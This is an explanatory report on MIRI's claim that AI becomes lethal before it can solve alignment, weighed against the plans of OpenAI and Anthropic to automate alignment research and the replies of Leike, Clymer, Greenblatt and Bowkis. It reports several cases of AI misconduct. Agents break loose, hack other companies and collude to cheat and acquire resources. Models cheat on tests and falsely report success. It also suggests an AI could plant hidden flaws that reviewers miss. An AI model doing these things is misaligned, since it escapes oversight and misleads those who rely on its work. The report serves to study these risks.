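# MIRI's case that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment

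## What MIRI claims and which plan it rejects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. MIRI holds that an AI able to work out how to make powerful AI safe would already be able to destroy humanity. The leading AI companies intend to have AI do much of that safety research. MIRI thinks nobody can rely on this plan, and it asks governments to make an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI.

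Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to MIRI, Yudkowsky had realised that getting such a machine to share human values was itself a problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to that problem. Progress was slow, and in 2020 the leadership lost confidence that MIRI's research, or the field's, would succeed in time. Since 2023, MIRI has put much of its effort into warning the public and governments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, conclude that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

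Superintelligence here means AI substantially better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. MIRI illustrates both with a tiger that someone trains, using a whip, not to eat people. The tiger learns which acts bring the whip, but it does not come to care whether the trainer lives. If the trainer forgets to feed it, it may eat the trainer anyway. A somewhat smarter tiger would not need to be hungry to attack, because it could work out that the whipping stops when the trainer is dead. A superintelligence would be like a tiger far cleverer than its trainer. An aligned tiger would leave the trainer alone even if there were no whip.

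MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the general case for expecting extinction. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and developers can add more chips. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, and a system that does this reliably has to keep pursuing its goal and work around obstacles, including people. Developers cannot set that goal directly. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, and MIRI expects the result to be an unpredictable proxy for the goal they intended, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals that crave sugar. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to remove humanity, or would kill everyone as a side effect of its building projects. MIRI's research leadership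 puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon, a judgement for which the essay gives no calculation.

### The companies' plan

The companies agree that they have no solution yet. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI wrote that it could not steer a potentially superintelligent AI, because its training methods depended on people judging an AI's output, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence in stages. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the plan, describes the last stage as using the automated researcher "to solve the rest of the problem".

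Most of the human work would go into making the first automated researcher trustworthy. The team planned to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade alone, with other AI systems helping. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and set a four-year deadline. It disbanded the team ten months later, amid a wave of resignations, and Leike accused the company of cutting corners on safety and giving the team too few resources.

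Leike, who now works at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave the plan its clearest recent statement in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026: "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike thinks this is easier because alignment researchers can understand work in their own field by a system at their own level, and because a human-level AI could eventually solve the problem if humans could. Leike concedes that aligning models whose actions people can no longer follow remains unsolved, and that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear score, without much progress. Alignment research is itself such a task, though Leike thinks people can measure progress on many parts of it.

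Anthropic's official statements are more guarded about current models. In April 2026, after copies of Claude had done well on one narrow alignment problem, Anthropic warned in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that the result does not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists. In August, it wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans, the company "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors".

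One of OpenAI's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed the goals in June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), where they wrote that sufficient progress on alignment would need AIs "to iterate alongside us". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its interim goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same document, it admits that it does not know how to get safely to AI that improves itself without human help and stays aligned.

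In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on the same day, Pachocki agrees with MIRI more than one would expect from OpenAI's head of research. Like MIRI, Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". No satisfactory theory exists of how an AI's values carry over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that anyone can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before acting, is also becoming less reliable. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and calls for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination. Pachocki still wants to use automated research to work on alignment, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), reads the essay as ultimately relying on automated alignment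 researchers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a slower pace. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and adds that pacing "does not mean halting". MIRI can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers, and much of the disagreement is about how much time alignment needs.

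### Three things the plan can mean

"Having AI do the alignment research" covers at least three arrangements, and people on both sides move between them without notice.

The mildest form is assistance, in which people choose the questions and judge the answers while AI writes code, runs experiments and reads logs. This is already ordinary practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that people were still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. At OpenAI, AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

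Under supervised replacement, the AI does the researcher's whole job, including coming up with ideas, and people review its output. OpenAI's target for 2028, an AI researcher working "under human supervision", fits this description, as does most of Leike's essay.

Handover means that people adopt the AI's solution because they trust the AI, without being able to follow the work themselves. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, describes a version of this. Once models are broadly superhuman and act in ways people struggle to understand, automated systems take over the remaining safety research. The essay requires decisive success on the core problems before then, so the handover covers only what is left. Anthropic's remark about Claude aligning its successors is less clearly limited. Leike's formula combines supervision with handover, since people can read the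 AI's work and also trust it more than themselves. Once they can no longer follow the work, they can't supervise it and have to rely on trust.

MIRI does not sort the plan this way, so working out its position takes some inference. It accepts that AI already provides assistance. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that AI is speeding up software development, including AI research. Its concern there is where this speedup leads as each generation of AI helps build the next.

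MIRI has serious doubts about supervised replacement. Training on human ratings, it writes, "breaks down completely" once people cannot fully understand the solutions an AI proposes, and a reviewer would face the same limit. Even when the proposals come from humans, MIRI does not expect a well-funded crash programme to pick out the alignment methods that would not kill everyone, because too few experts can tell good proposals from bad ones and many people have strong incentives to oversell their own.

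*The Problem* rejects handover outright: "Plans to align ASI using unaligned AIs are similarly unsound" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Its only other sentence on the subject refers readers to a 2024 MIRI paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, on the hazards of using unaligned AI for "work as complex as alignment research". The objection therefore depends on how demanding the work is, and may well not apply to a coding assistant. But the companies dispute the assumption that the AI would be unaligned. Leike proposes to align the human-level researcher first, while people can still understand it, and only then to rely on it. To answer Leike, MIRI has to show that this researcher would be either too weak for the job or too dangerous to trust.

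### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from MIRI's writings, organized to make the points of disagreement easier to find. In it, "lethal capability" means the level of ability at which an AI could permanently disempower or kill humanity if it wanted to. The "first critical try" is the first time anyone relies on an alignment method with an AI that could kill everyone if the method fails.

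1. Solving alignment takes an AI of lethal capability, whose goals nobody can yet trust.
2. People could not check that AI's answer well enough to do without the trust.
3. Nobody could repair a mistake made on the first critical try.

Therefore AI development must stop before anyone builds such a system, and must stay stopped until people have solved alignment some other way.

Premise 1 includes the claim that AI reaches lethal capability no later than it becomes able to solve alignment. This report calls this the ordering claim. MIRI's argument still holds if the two abilities arrive together, because the companies would need the AI's help to solve alignment but couldn't trust that help until alignment was solved.

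Each premise rules out a different way to solve alignment safely. If an AI too weak to threaten anyone could solve alignment, companies could use it and build nothing stronger until it had finished. If people could check a proposed solution, they could accept it from an AI they distrust, just as a mathematician can accept a proof from a known liar after checking every line. If mistakes were survivable, developers could continue as they do now, trying things and fixing what fails. MIRI agrees that this trial and error is how today's models came to behave as well as they do.

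Leike replies mostly to the first two premises, arguing that a human-level researcher is enough and that people can read its work. The weak point is that "human-level" describes one copy, while OpenAI's original plan was to run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power. MIRI describes the least a superintelligence could be as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to nearly two centuries of thinking a week. MIRI allows that experiments would slow such a nation down. Still, a large enough team of fast automated researchers starts to resemble it, so the claim that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment has to be judged for the whole team and the access it has, not just for the skill of one copy.

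Premise 3 rests on the idea that tests on an AI with no real chance of taking over may be poor evidence of what it would do with one. MIRI compares this to giving a candidate power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse high office. *Alignment is not solved* partly answers this by arguing that the path from today's models to an automated researcher looks continuous, so developers can adjust their safeguards with each model. Small steps would reduce how far developers have to extrapolate from one model to the next, but some model would still be the first with a real opportunity to take over. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how well tests on earlier models would predict what that model does.

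The three premises, if granted, together show that AI-made alignment is unsafe to rely on. To justify a halt, MIRI also has to hold that no other route to alignment will be ready in time, and that governments could enforce a halt with benefits that outweigh its harms. MIRI does hold the first, saying that the problem is not on track to be solved before the companies succeed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the whole framing of the choice, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so building it is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

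### What MIRI does not claim

MIRI's fear depends on AI being useful for research, since it expects a superintelligence to win any conflict with humanity by inventing better technology. The claim that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment does not imply that today's models could kill everyone, or that every AI able to do so would. An aligned AI would not, but according to premise 1, nobody could yet tell whether an AI was aligned.

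The forecast of extinction is conditional too, since Yudkowsky and Soares tie it to current techniques and current understanding. MIRI expects that AI could in principle be built without the defects it describes, but calls this a long-term hope, out of reach for systems built in the near future.

MIRI has not given up on alignment research. In its 2024 strategy documents, it puts policy and public communication first but continues some technical work. The halt MIRI wants would last "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", so someone has to solve it in the meantime. MIRI wants human researchers to have decades for that, if they need them, before anyone builds an AI that could solve it for them.

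## Would an AI able to solve alignment already be dangerous?

In chapter 11 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment. The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, covers the question "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" They consider two versions of this idea, which they call "superalignment", borrowing OpenAI's word. In the weak version, fairly unintelligent AIs help people interpret other networks. That might work, but people who can see that an AI has dangerous goals still have to know how to build one without them. In the strong version, AI works out how to align a superintelligence. They write, "A merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either." They think this version is self-defeating because it would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such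 an AI before solving alignment.

The conclusion that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous depends on four premises: alignment requires new science, not just more labour; an AI that can do such science pursues long-range goals; the same ability is useful for taking power; and current training cannot give the AI goals that people can trust.

### From doing science to taking power

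In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the textbook would contain the simple ideas that work. Machine learning has a precedent. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile component called the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. If alignment is missing ideas like that, a thousand diligent assistants may never supply them. But ordinary human researchers found the simpler function after a lot of trial and error, so the example is better evidence that alignment needs discoveries than that only a superhuman mind could make them.

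Yudkowsky also argued in 2022 that no weak AI could end the danger. A company with a safe AI would still have rivals, and one of them might build an unsafe AI months later, so someone would have to stop them all. As a rough measure of the power this would take, he used the ability to destroy every AI chip in the world, though he wasn't recommending it. He argued that an AI this powerful would be deadly if misaligned, so an AI too weak to be deadly couldn't stop the rivals. But this argument is about stopping competitors, and it assumes that governments won't do so. If governments enforced the halt that MIRI now asks for, a weak AI would only have to help with alignment research. The 2022 argument therefore supports the claim that AI will become lethal before it can solve alignment less than it seems to.

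Soares (2023) makes the link between science and goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels, if anything. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. An AI that finishes long projects has to be persistent in the same way, so Soares thinks that skill at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact.

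Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, replied that this definition is too easy to satisfy. A language model asked how to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles, but the next prompt can give it a different aim. The usual arguments for AI risk depend on an AI having wants that people can't control or test. Christiano thinks Soares's argument is persuasive because it switches between the two meanings.

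Soares gives a partial answer by considering a case where people only ask the AI for plans and carry them out themselves. Nobody can write out a programme of biological research in advance, because each result changes what to do next, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly large. The AI would have to direct the work as results came in, so people would have to align it anyway. This shows that research needs an AI that keeps adapting, but not that the AI would resist a change of aim. Another commenter suggested having people rate each hour of work by how promising it looked, so that the AI would learn to care about the rating rather than a distant result. For alignment research, that depends on raters who can recognise progress.

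The third step is easier to accept, because planning, programming and understanding people are useful both for working in a laboratory and for escaping from one. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where no one can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. But taking over also requires access to the outside world and some way to hold on to power, and an AI that is good at research might have neither.

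Soares admits to giving even less argument for the fourth step. The step rests on MIRI's comparison with evolution, and Soares adds that birth control showed how far what humans want differs from passing on their genes. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer draws the opposite lesson in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). He points out that most people still want children, and that many want their own rather than a genetically superior donor's. Both observations are true, which makes evolution a poor guide to how far an AI's training will carry over.

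Today's models are some evidence against the fourth step. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most of them "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what an average human would, but remains very worried about future models. A reviewer of Soares's post pointed out that an AI, like a person, could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. Soares's post does not discuss this possibility. This is the most important gap in the argument, because a capable AI with goals would be safe to use if those goals were good.

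### The circularity objection

Even if such an AI is possible, the question remains of who would make it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay about AI systems that design successively better AI systems, the AI researcher and game theorist Vincent Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". Suppose people start this process with an alignment-research AI in charge of keeping it safe, and then step back. After that, the combined system either is aligned with humanity or isn't. The last alignment work people did was to make the research AI trustworthy, and they had to get that right without the help it was supposed to give.

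Conitzer considers one exception, which is that the AI might simulate human beings faithfully enough to go on consulting them. This would arguably count as further human input, but nobody can do it now. A less faithful simulation would depend on the AI's learned model of people, which is the sort of thing the alignment work already had to get right.

Conitzer also doubts that people know what this last piece of work would have to guard against. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting the process safely. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure the AI would not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer thought they varied so much because the members were imagining quite different futures. Conitzer is happy for AI to help with alignment, but calls relying on an automated process a "Hail Mary" that would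 be better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway.

The circularity objection correctly implies that people must align the research AI themselves, but it doesn't establish how hard that would be. If it's as hard as aligning a superintelligence, handing over the work gains nothing. If it's much easier, the companies' plan is a sensible way to turn a hard problem into an easier one. MIRI's critics mostly argue that it is easier.

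### Does the research AI have to be a genius?

Clymer thinks an AI takeover is plausible and objects mainly to MIRI's near-certainty. In Clymer's first story, developers build AIs that resemble the most competent and trustworthy people alive, then have 10,000 of them work on the remaining problems at ten times human speed. Developers would have to trust these AIs with any amount of power. Clymer calls this the "god emperor test" and admits that most humans would fail it.

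In the second story, developers need only an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months. Clymer expects that people will still be able to check tasks of that length. The developers ask this AI to build one they can trust with 24-month tasks, and that one builds the next, so no AI has to align one far smarter than itself. Clymer suggests two ways for a weaker AI to train a stronger one. Many copies of the weaker AI could grade the stronger one together, or the weaker AI could collect old forecasting questions, withhold the answers and grade the stronger AI's attempts.

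Clymer agrees that an early AI in this chain might be able to seize power, but it would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on, and Clymer sees no strong reason to expect that. MIRI claims that training in safe conditions won't carry over to dangerous ones. Clymer replies that the AI is never put in charge of anything unfamiliar. The plan could therefore still work even if AI became capable of lethal harm before it could solve alignment. Clymer grants that thousands of copies might together outthink any genius, but asks why copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

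One critic pointed out under the post that small losses add up: if alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has about a two-in-three chance of surviving twenty. Clymer's defence is that each generation also puts more work into overseeing the next, so the odds need not stay fixed. The same critic doubted that solving one alignment problem helps much with the next. For instance, a way to stop a model from making up facts does little to stop it from flattering its users. Another commenter argued that any AI able to do a year of valuable research could also ask itself why it was doing that research.

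Evidence from 2025 partly supported both sides. A researcher who had tested OpenAI's o3 model for covert misbehaviour wrote in the same discussion that countermeasures reduced it but did not eliminate it, even in easy cases. The researcher agreed with Clymer that current models were not consistent schemers. Clymer added that if a model schemes only rarely, other copies of it will usually report the scheming. This is reassuring if misbehaviour is occasional, but it doesn't help if every copy has the same reason to misbehave.

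Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also argue that the AI which takes over alignment work need not be superintelligent. It only needs to be capable enough to replace human safety researchers and aligned well enough to keep aligning its successors. Greenblatt thinks this is far easier than aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly. A critic objected that the plan assumes someone has already solved alignment, the same circularity Conitzer described. Greenblatt replied that the plan doesn't need a general solution, only a way to make one particular AI safe enough, even if the same methods would fail on a much stronger one.

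Greenblatt guessed that an AI at this level would have about a 40% chance of scheming against its developers by default, and that safety work might cut that risk by two-thirds. If the book is right about human-level AI, Greenblatt's AI would be trustworthy but unable to solve alignment, though Greenblatt has in mind more than 100,000 copies working far faster than people.

### Learning on the way up

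In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often conflates needing to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection in 2025, that the book's argument leaned on a sudden jump in ability, whereas gradual progress would give people a series of intermediate AIs to study and use.

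Yudkowsky conceded in 2022 that weaker systems can teach people a lot. But he thinks some problems won't appear until an AI is strong enough to have them, such as behaving well in order to deceive its developers. If a superintelligence's alignment problems appear one after another and deception comes about midway, half of them would first appear after it. People could try to provoke those later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to guess what the problems were. How much gradual progress helps depends on whether the later problems resemble the earlier ones, and neither side can yet show whether they do.

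By November 2026 Christiano had become much more alarmed. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but spoke as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Without a slowdown, he saw a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He thought even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be impossible for people to control. He put the risk of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

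Christiano thinks that no current approach has more than a 50% chance on its own of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. He shares much of MIRI's fear, but MIRI rejects this plan. Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, partly because a lab that had lost them could no longer risk slowing down if its AI went wrong.

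### How long the window might be

If AI could solve alignment before it reached lethal capability, a scale from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, could help estimate how long people would have to use it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

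Suppose, for illustration, that AI can solve alignment at a horizon $H_A$ and becomes lethal at a horizon $H_L$. The window between them, in months, is

$$W = 3.6 \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_L}{H_A}\right).$$

The ordering claim means that $W$ is zero or negative. If the horizon at which AI becomes lethal is four times the horizon at which it can solve alignment, the thresholds are two doublings apart and $W$ is 7.2 months. No one has measured either threshold. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach Clymer's 12-month tasks after a little over six doublings, or in about 22 months.

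Seven months may be a long time for AI. At Clymer's ten times human speed, each copy would do six years of thinking in that time. Greenblatt supposes forty times, which gives 24 years, and has guessed that the equivalent of 20 years' work by a very large team would be enough for a lasting solution. MIRI can imagine alignment taking several generations. Running more copies would not make up the difference if each discovery depends on the one before it, which Clymer concedes could matter a great deal. Faster thinking would not shorten experiments that take a month.

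The window also helps only a company that notices it and holds back. The AIs that could do alignment research could also make AI more capable, and in Greenblatt's estimate the company spends 95% of its resources on making AI more capable. A critic objected that nobody would get so much alignment work out of AIs without a substantial slowdown. Greenblatt disagreed but expected to shift towards a higher estimate of the risk.

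The doubling time may also change. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic takes METR's findings on AI-driven research at Anthropic as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. If the doubling time halved, the window would halve too. Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven progress produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. MIRI can point to Go as a precedent for AI spending very little time at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has a clear winner, which makes practice much easier than in alignment research.

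### Which abilities come first

The larger problem with the calculation is that it puts both thresholds on one scale. An AI could be very good at theory and bad at conspiring, or the reverse, and then we couldn't infer much from a single number about which threshold it will cross first.

The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that AI can make great discoveries without being lethal. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. Many results in computer science relied on this conjecture. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196*. AI exceeded humanity's geniuses on these problems without seizing power, which contradicts the view that genius in one field must bring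 lethal capability with it.

Alignment may differ from mathematics because nobody can check an AI's values as reliably as a computer can check a proof. AI could therefore improve quickly at mathematics without improving as much at alignment. Hacking is more like mathematics, because it is clear whether a break-in worked. The UK AI Security Institute found very strong hacking ability in the same generation of models, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI first masters the skills that are easiest to score, some dangerous skills will arrive before skill at alignment, which is roughly what MIRI fears. That would support the ordering claim for a reason that has little to do with Soares's argument about wanting. It would also be a tendency of current training, which companies could try to change.

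In *One Year Closer*, an anniversary post written with Duncan Sabien in September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the year's events as a warning. They say AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources and internet access. They chose leaders, and some made sacrifices for the others. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and in August it emerged that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

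These agents were well short of lethal capability, since people wiped them out more than once. But their behaviour is close to what Soares predicted of AI that works persistently at hard tasks, and it fits poorly with Clymer's expectation that AIs would keep following instructions on work similar to their training. Clymer could fairly answer that people caught the problem while they could still fix it. OpenAI's agents went from breaking loose to attacking other companies in about two months, and the public learned of it only afterwards.

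## Could people check the answer before relying on it?

MIRI's argument also depends on the claim that people can't reliably check an AI's alignment work or recover from a mistake on the first critical try. Soares argued in a 2023 essay that AI engineers build enormous networks without a theory of how they think, and that this creates three obstacles: research that helps people aim an AI also makes it more capable, real solutions are hard to tell from false ones, and theories rarely work on the first real try.

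Soares expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of hacks and coincidences. He thinks someone who untangles it will see how to make the network faster and more accurate, probably before seeing how to give it better goals. He also expects AI helpers to be useful for building stronger AI long before they are useful for alignment. One commenter replied that redesigning a network for efficiency requires knowing its algorithms in detail, but a few large-scale properties might be enough to predict that it will behave well in new situations. That may be true, but nobody has yet found properties that predict this reliably.

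To show why false solutions are a problem, Soares imagines that the world has already halted AI and regulators must decide who may resume. One company says its AI rarely uses bad words. Another has tests suggesting that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third plans to have a large bureaucracy of AIs work on alignment. The right answer may be that none of them knows enough, but a regulator who can't say what is missing will struggle to keep refusing people with money and status. Soares thinks regulators might be able to handle this if applicants first had to show that they understood how trained networks work. They could, for instance, write a small program by hand that does part of what a network does, or predict a network's odd failures before anyone sees them. In 2023 he judged that the field could do very little of this.

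Yudkowsky had gone further in 2022, claiming that people could not check any AI output that would be enough to end the danger. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, he argued, the AI is weaker than they are in that field. A plan they could not have made must rely on something they don't know. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out. This argument is too hasty when applied to research, because a good designer could teach the physics along with the design, and people often verify what they could not have discovered, as mathematicians did with the AI proofs of 2026.

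### What a check can establish

Each step in a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer can test every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. If all the steps pass, the theorem follows from its assumptions.

No computer can check the claim that a stronger AI will not seize power when it gets the chance. "Seize power" has no formal definition, nobody can list all the situations the AI will face, and the only direct test is to give the AI a real chance to seize power. So people test something else, such as a weaker model or a simulated opportunity, and judge how far the result applies to the real case. Even if they had a theorem about the network, they would have to judge whether it covered the behaviour they feared.

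When most proposals are wrong, even fairly good judges can approve more wrong ones than right ones. Suppose that 10% of proposals for aligning a superintelligence are right, and that reviewers pass 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposals are right, and a review passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. One review therefore passes 90 right proposals and 180 wrong ones, so a third of those that pass are right. A second, independent review leaves 81 right and 36 wrong, which raises the share to about 69%. If the second review repeated the first one's errors, it would pass the same 270 proposals, and the share would stay at a third. If an AI learned to get 60% of its wrong proposals past a single review, only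 one in seven of the proposals that passed would be right. The real figures matter a great deal, but nobody knows them.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike thinks the odds are better. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, he argued that judging work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. His most relevant example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which compared the decisions of different reviewing committees. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

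Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Reviewers who share a blind spot will also agree about papers that are wrong. Leike concedes that deliberate deception makes judging harder. An AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If people were afraid to run code an AI had written, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

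Leike thinks people can judge alignment research, and adds that if they couldn't, a human who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else either. This is a problem for MIRI, which wants human researchers to solve alignment. MIRI can answer that human researchers would have decades to argue and would not face an AI trying to fool them. Leike's rule in 2022 was to throw away any AI-produced research that people could not rigorously evaluate. If companies kept to that rule while racing one another, much of MIRI's objection would go away.

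### How honest research could mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI sabotages it. They consider a plan in which each AI works with human researchers to figure out how to align its successor and to estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps with the next one. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first AI is not scheming, but they worry that people will still end up confident in a safety assessment that is wrong.

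Alignment research involves many judgements that have no clear test and that people systematically get wrong, such as how much a test on a stand-in reveals about the real thing and how to add up the evidence. Ten papers might each give some evidence that the next AI is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how AIs behave, an error in that theory could undermine them all. The overall assessment could then be far too confident even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

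Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find:

- Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Some errors will look unlike human ones. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together.
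- AIs can produce so much research that reviewers hurry, and connections between papers become harder to trace.
- A solution for superintelligence may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow.

Current models give some support to the first reason. When developers set them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says AIs "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. But people caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has measured whether, after people have reviewed both, AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting by having an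 AI hide errors in a set of papers and seeing how many a second team can find.

Scientists usually recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, people might discover the error only after deploying a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to get the judgements right beforehand, and neither works yet. Developers could train AIs on similar tasks that are easier to mark, but they would have to mark the hard task to find out whether the skill carried over. Or they could break a hard judgement into small ones, for example by having two AIs debate it until a person has to settle only one point. No existing version of this has a good way to combine the small judgements when their errors are connected.

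Bowkis and colleagues treat these as open research problems and don't call for a halt. Still, their argument weakens the companies' plan in a way that Soares's account of what AIs want does not, because it applies even to a trustworthy AI. Leike hopes to trust the automated researcher where people can no longer follow its work, and it could be wrong there even if it deserved that trust.

### Starting with what people can check

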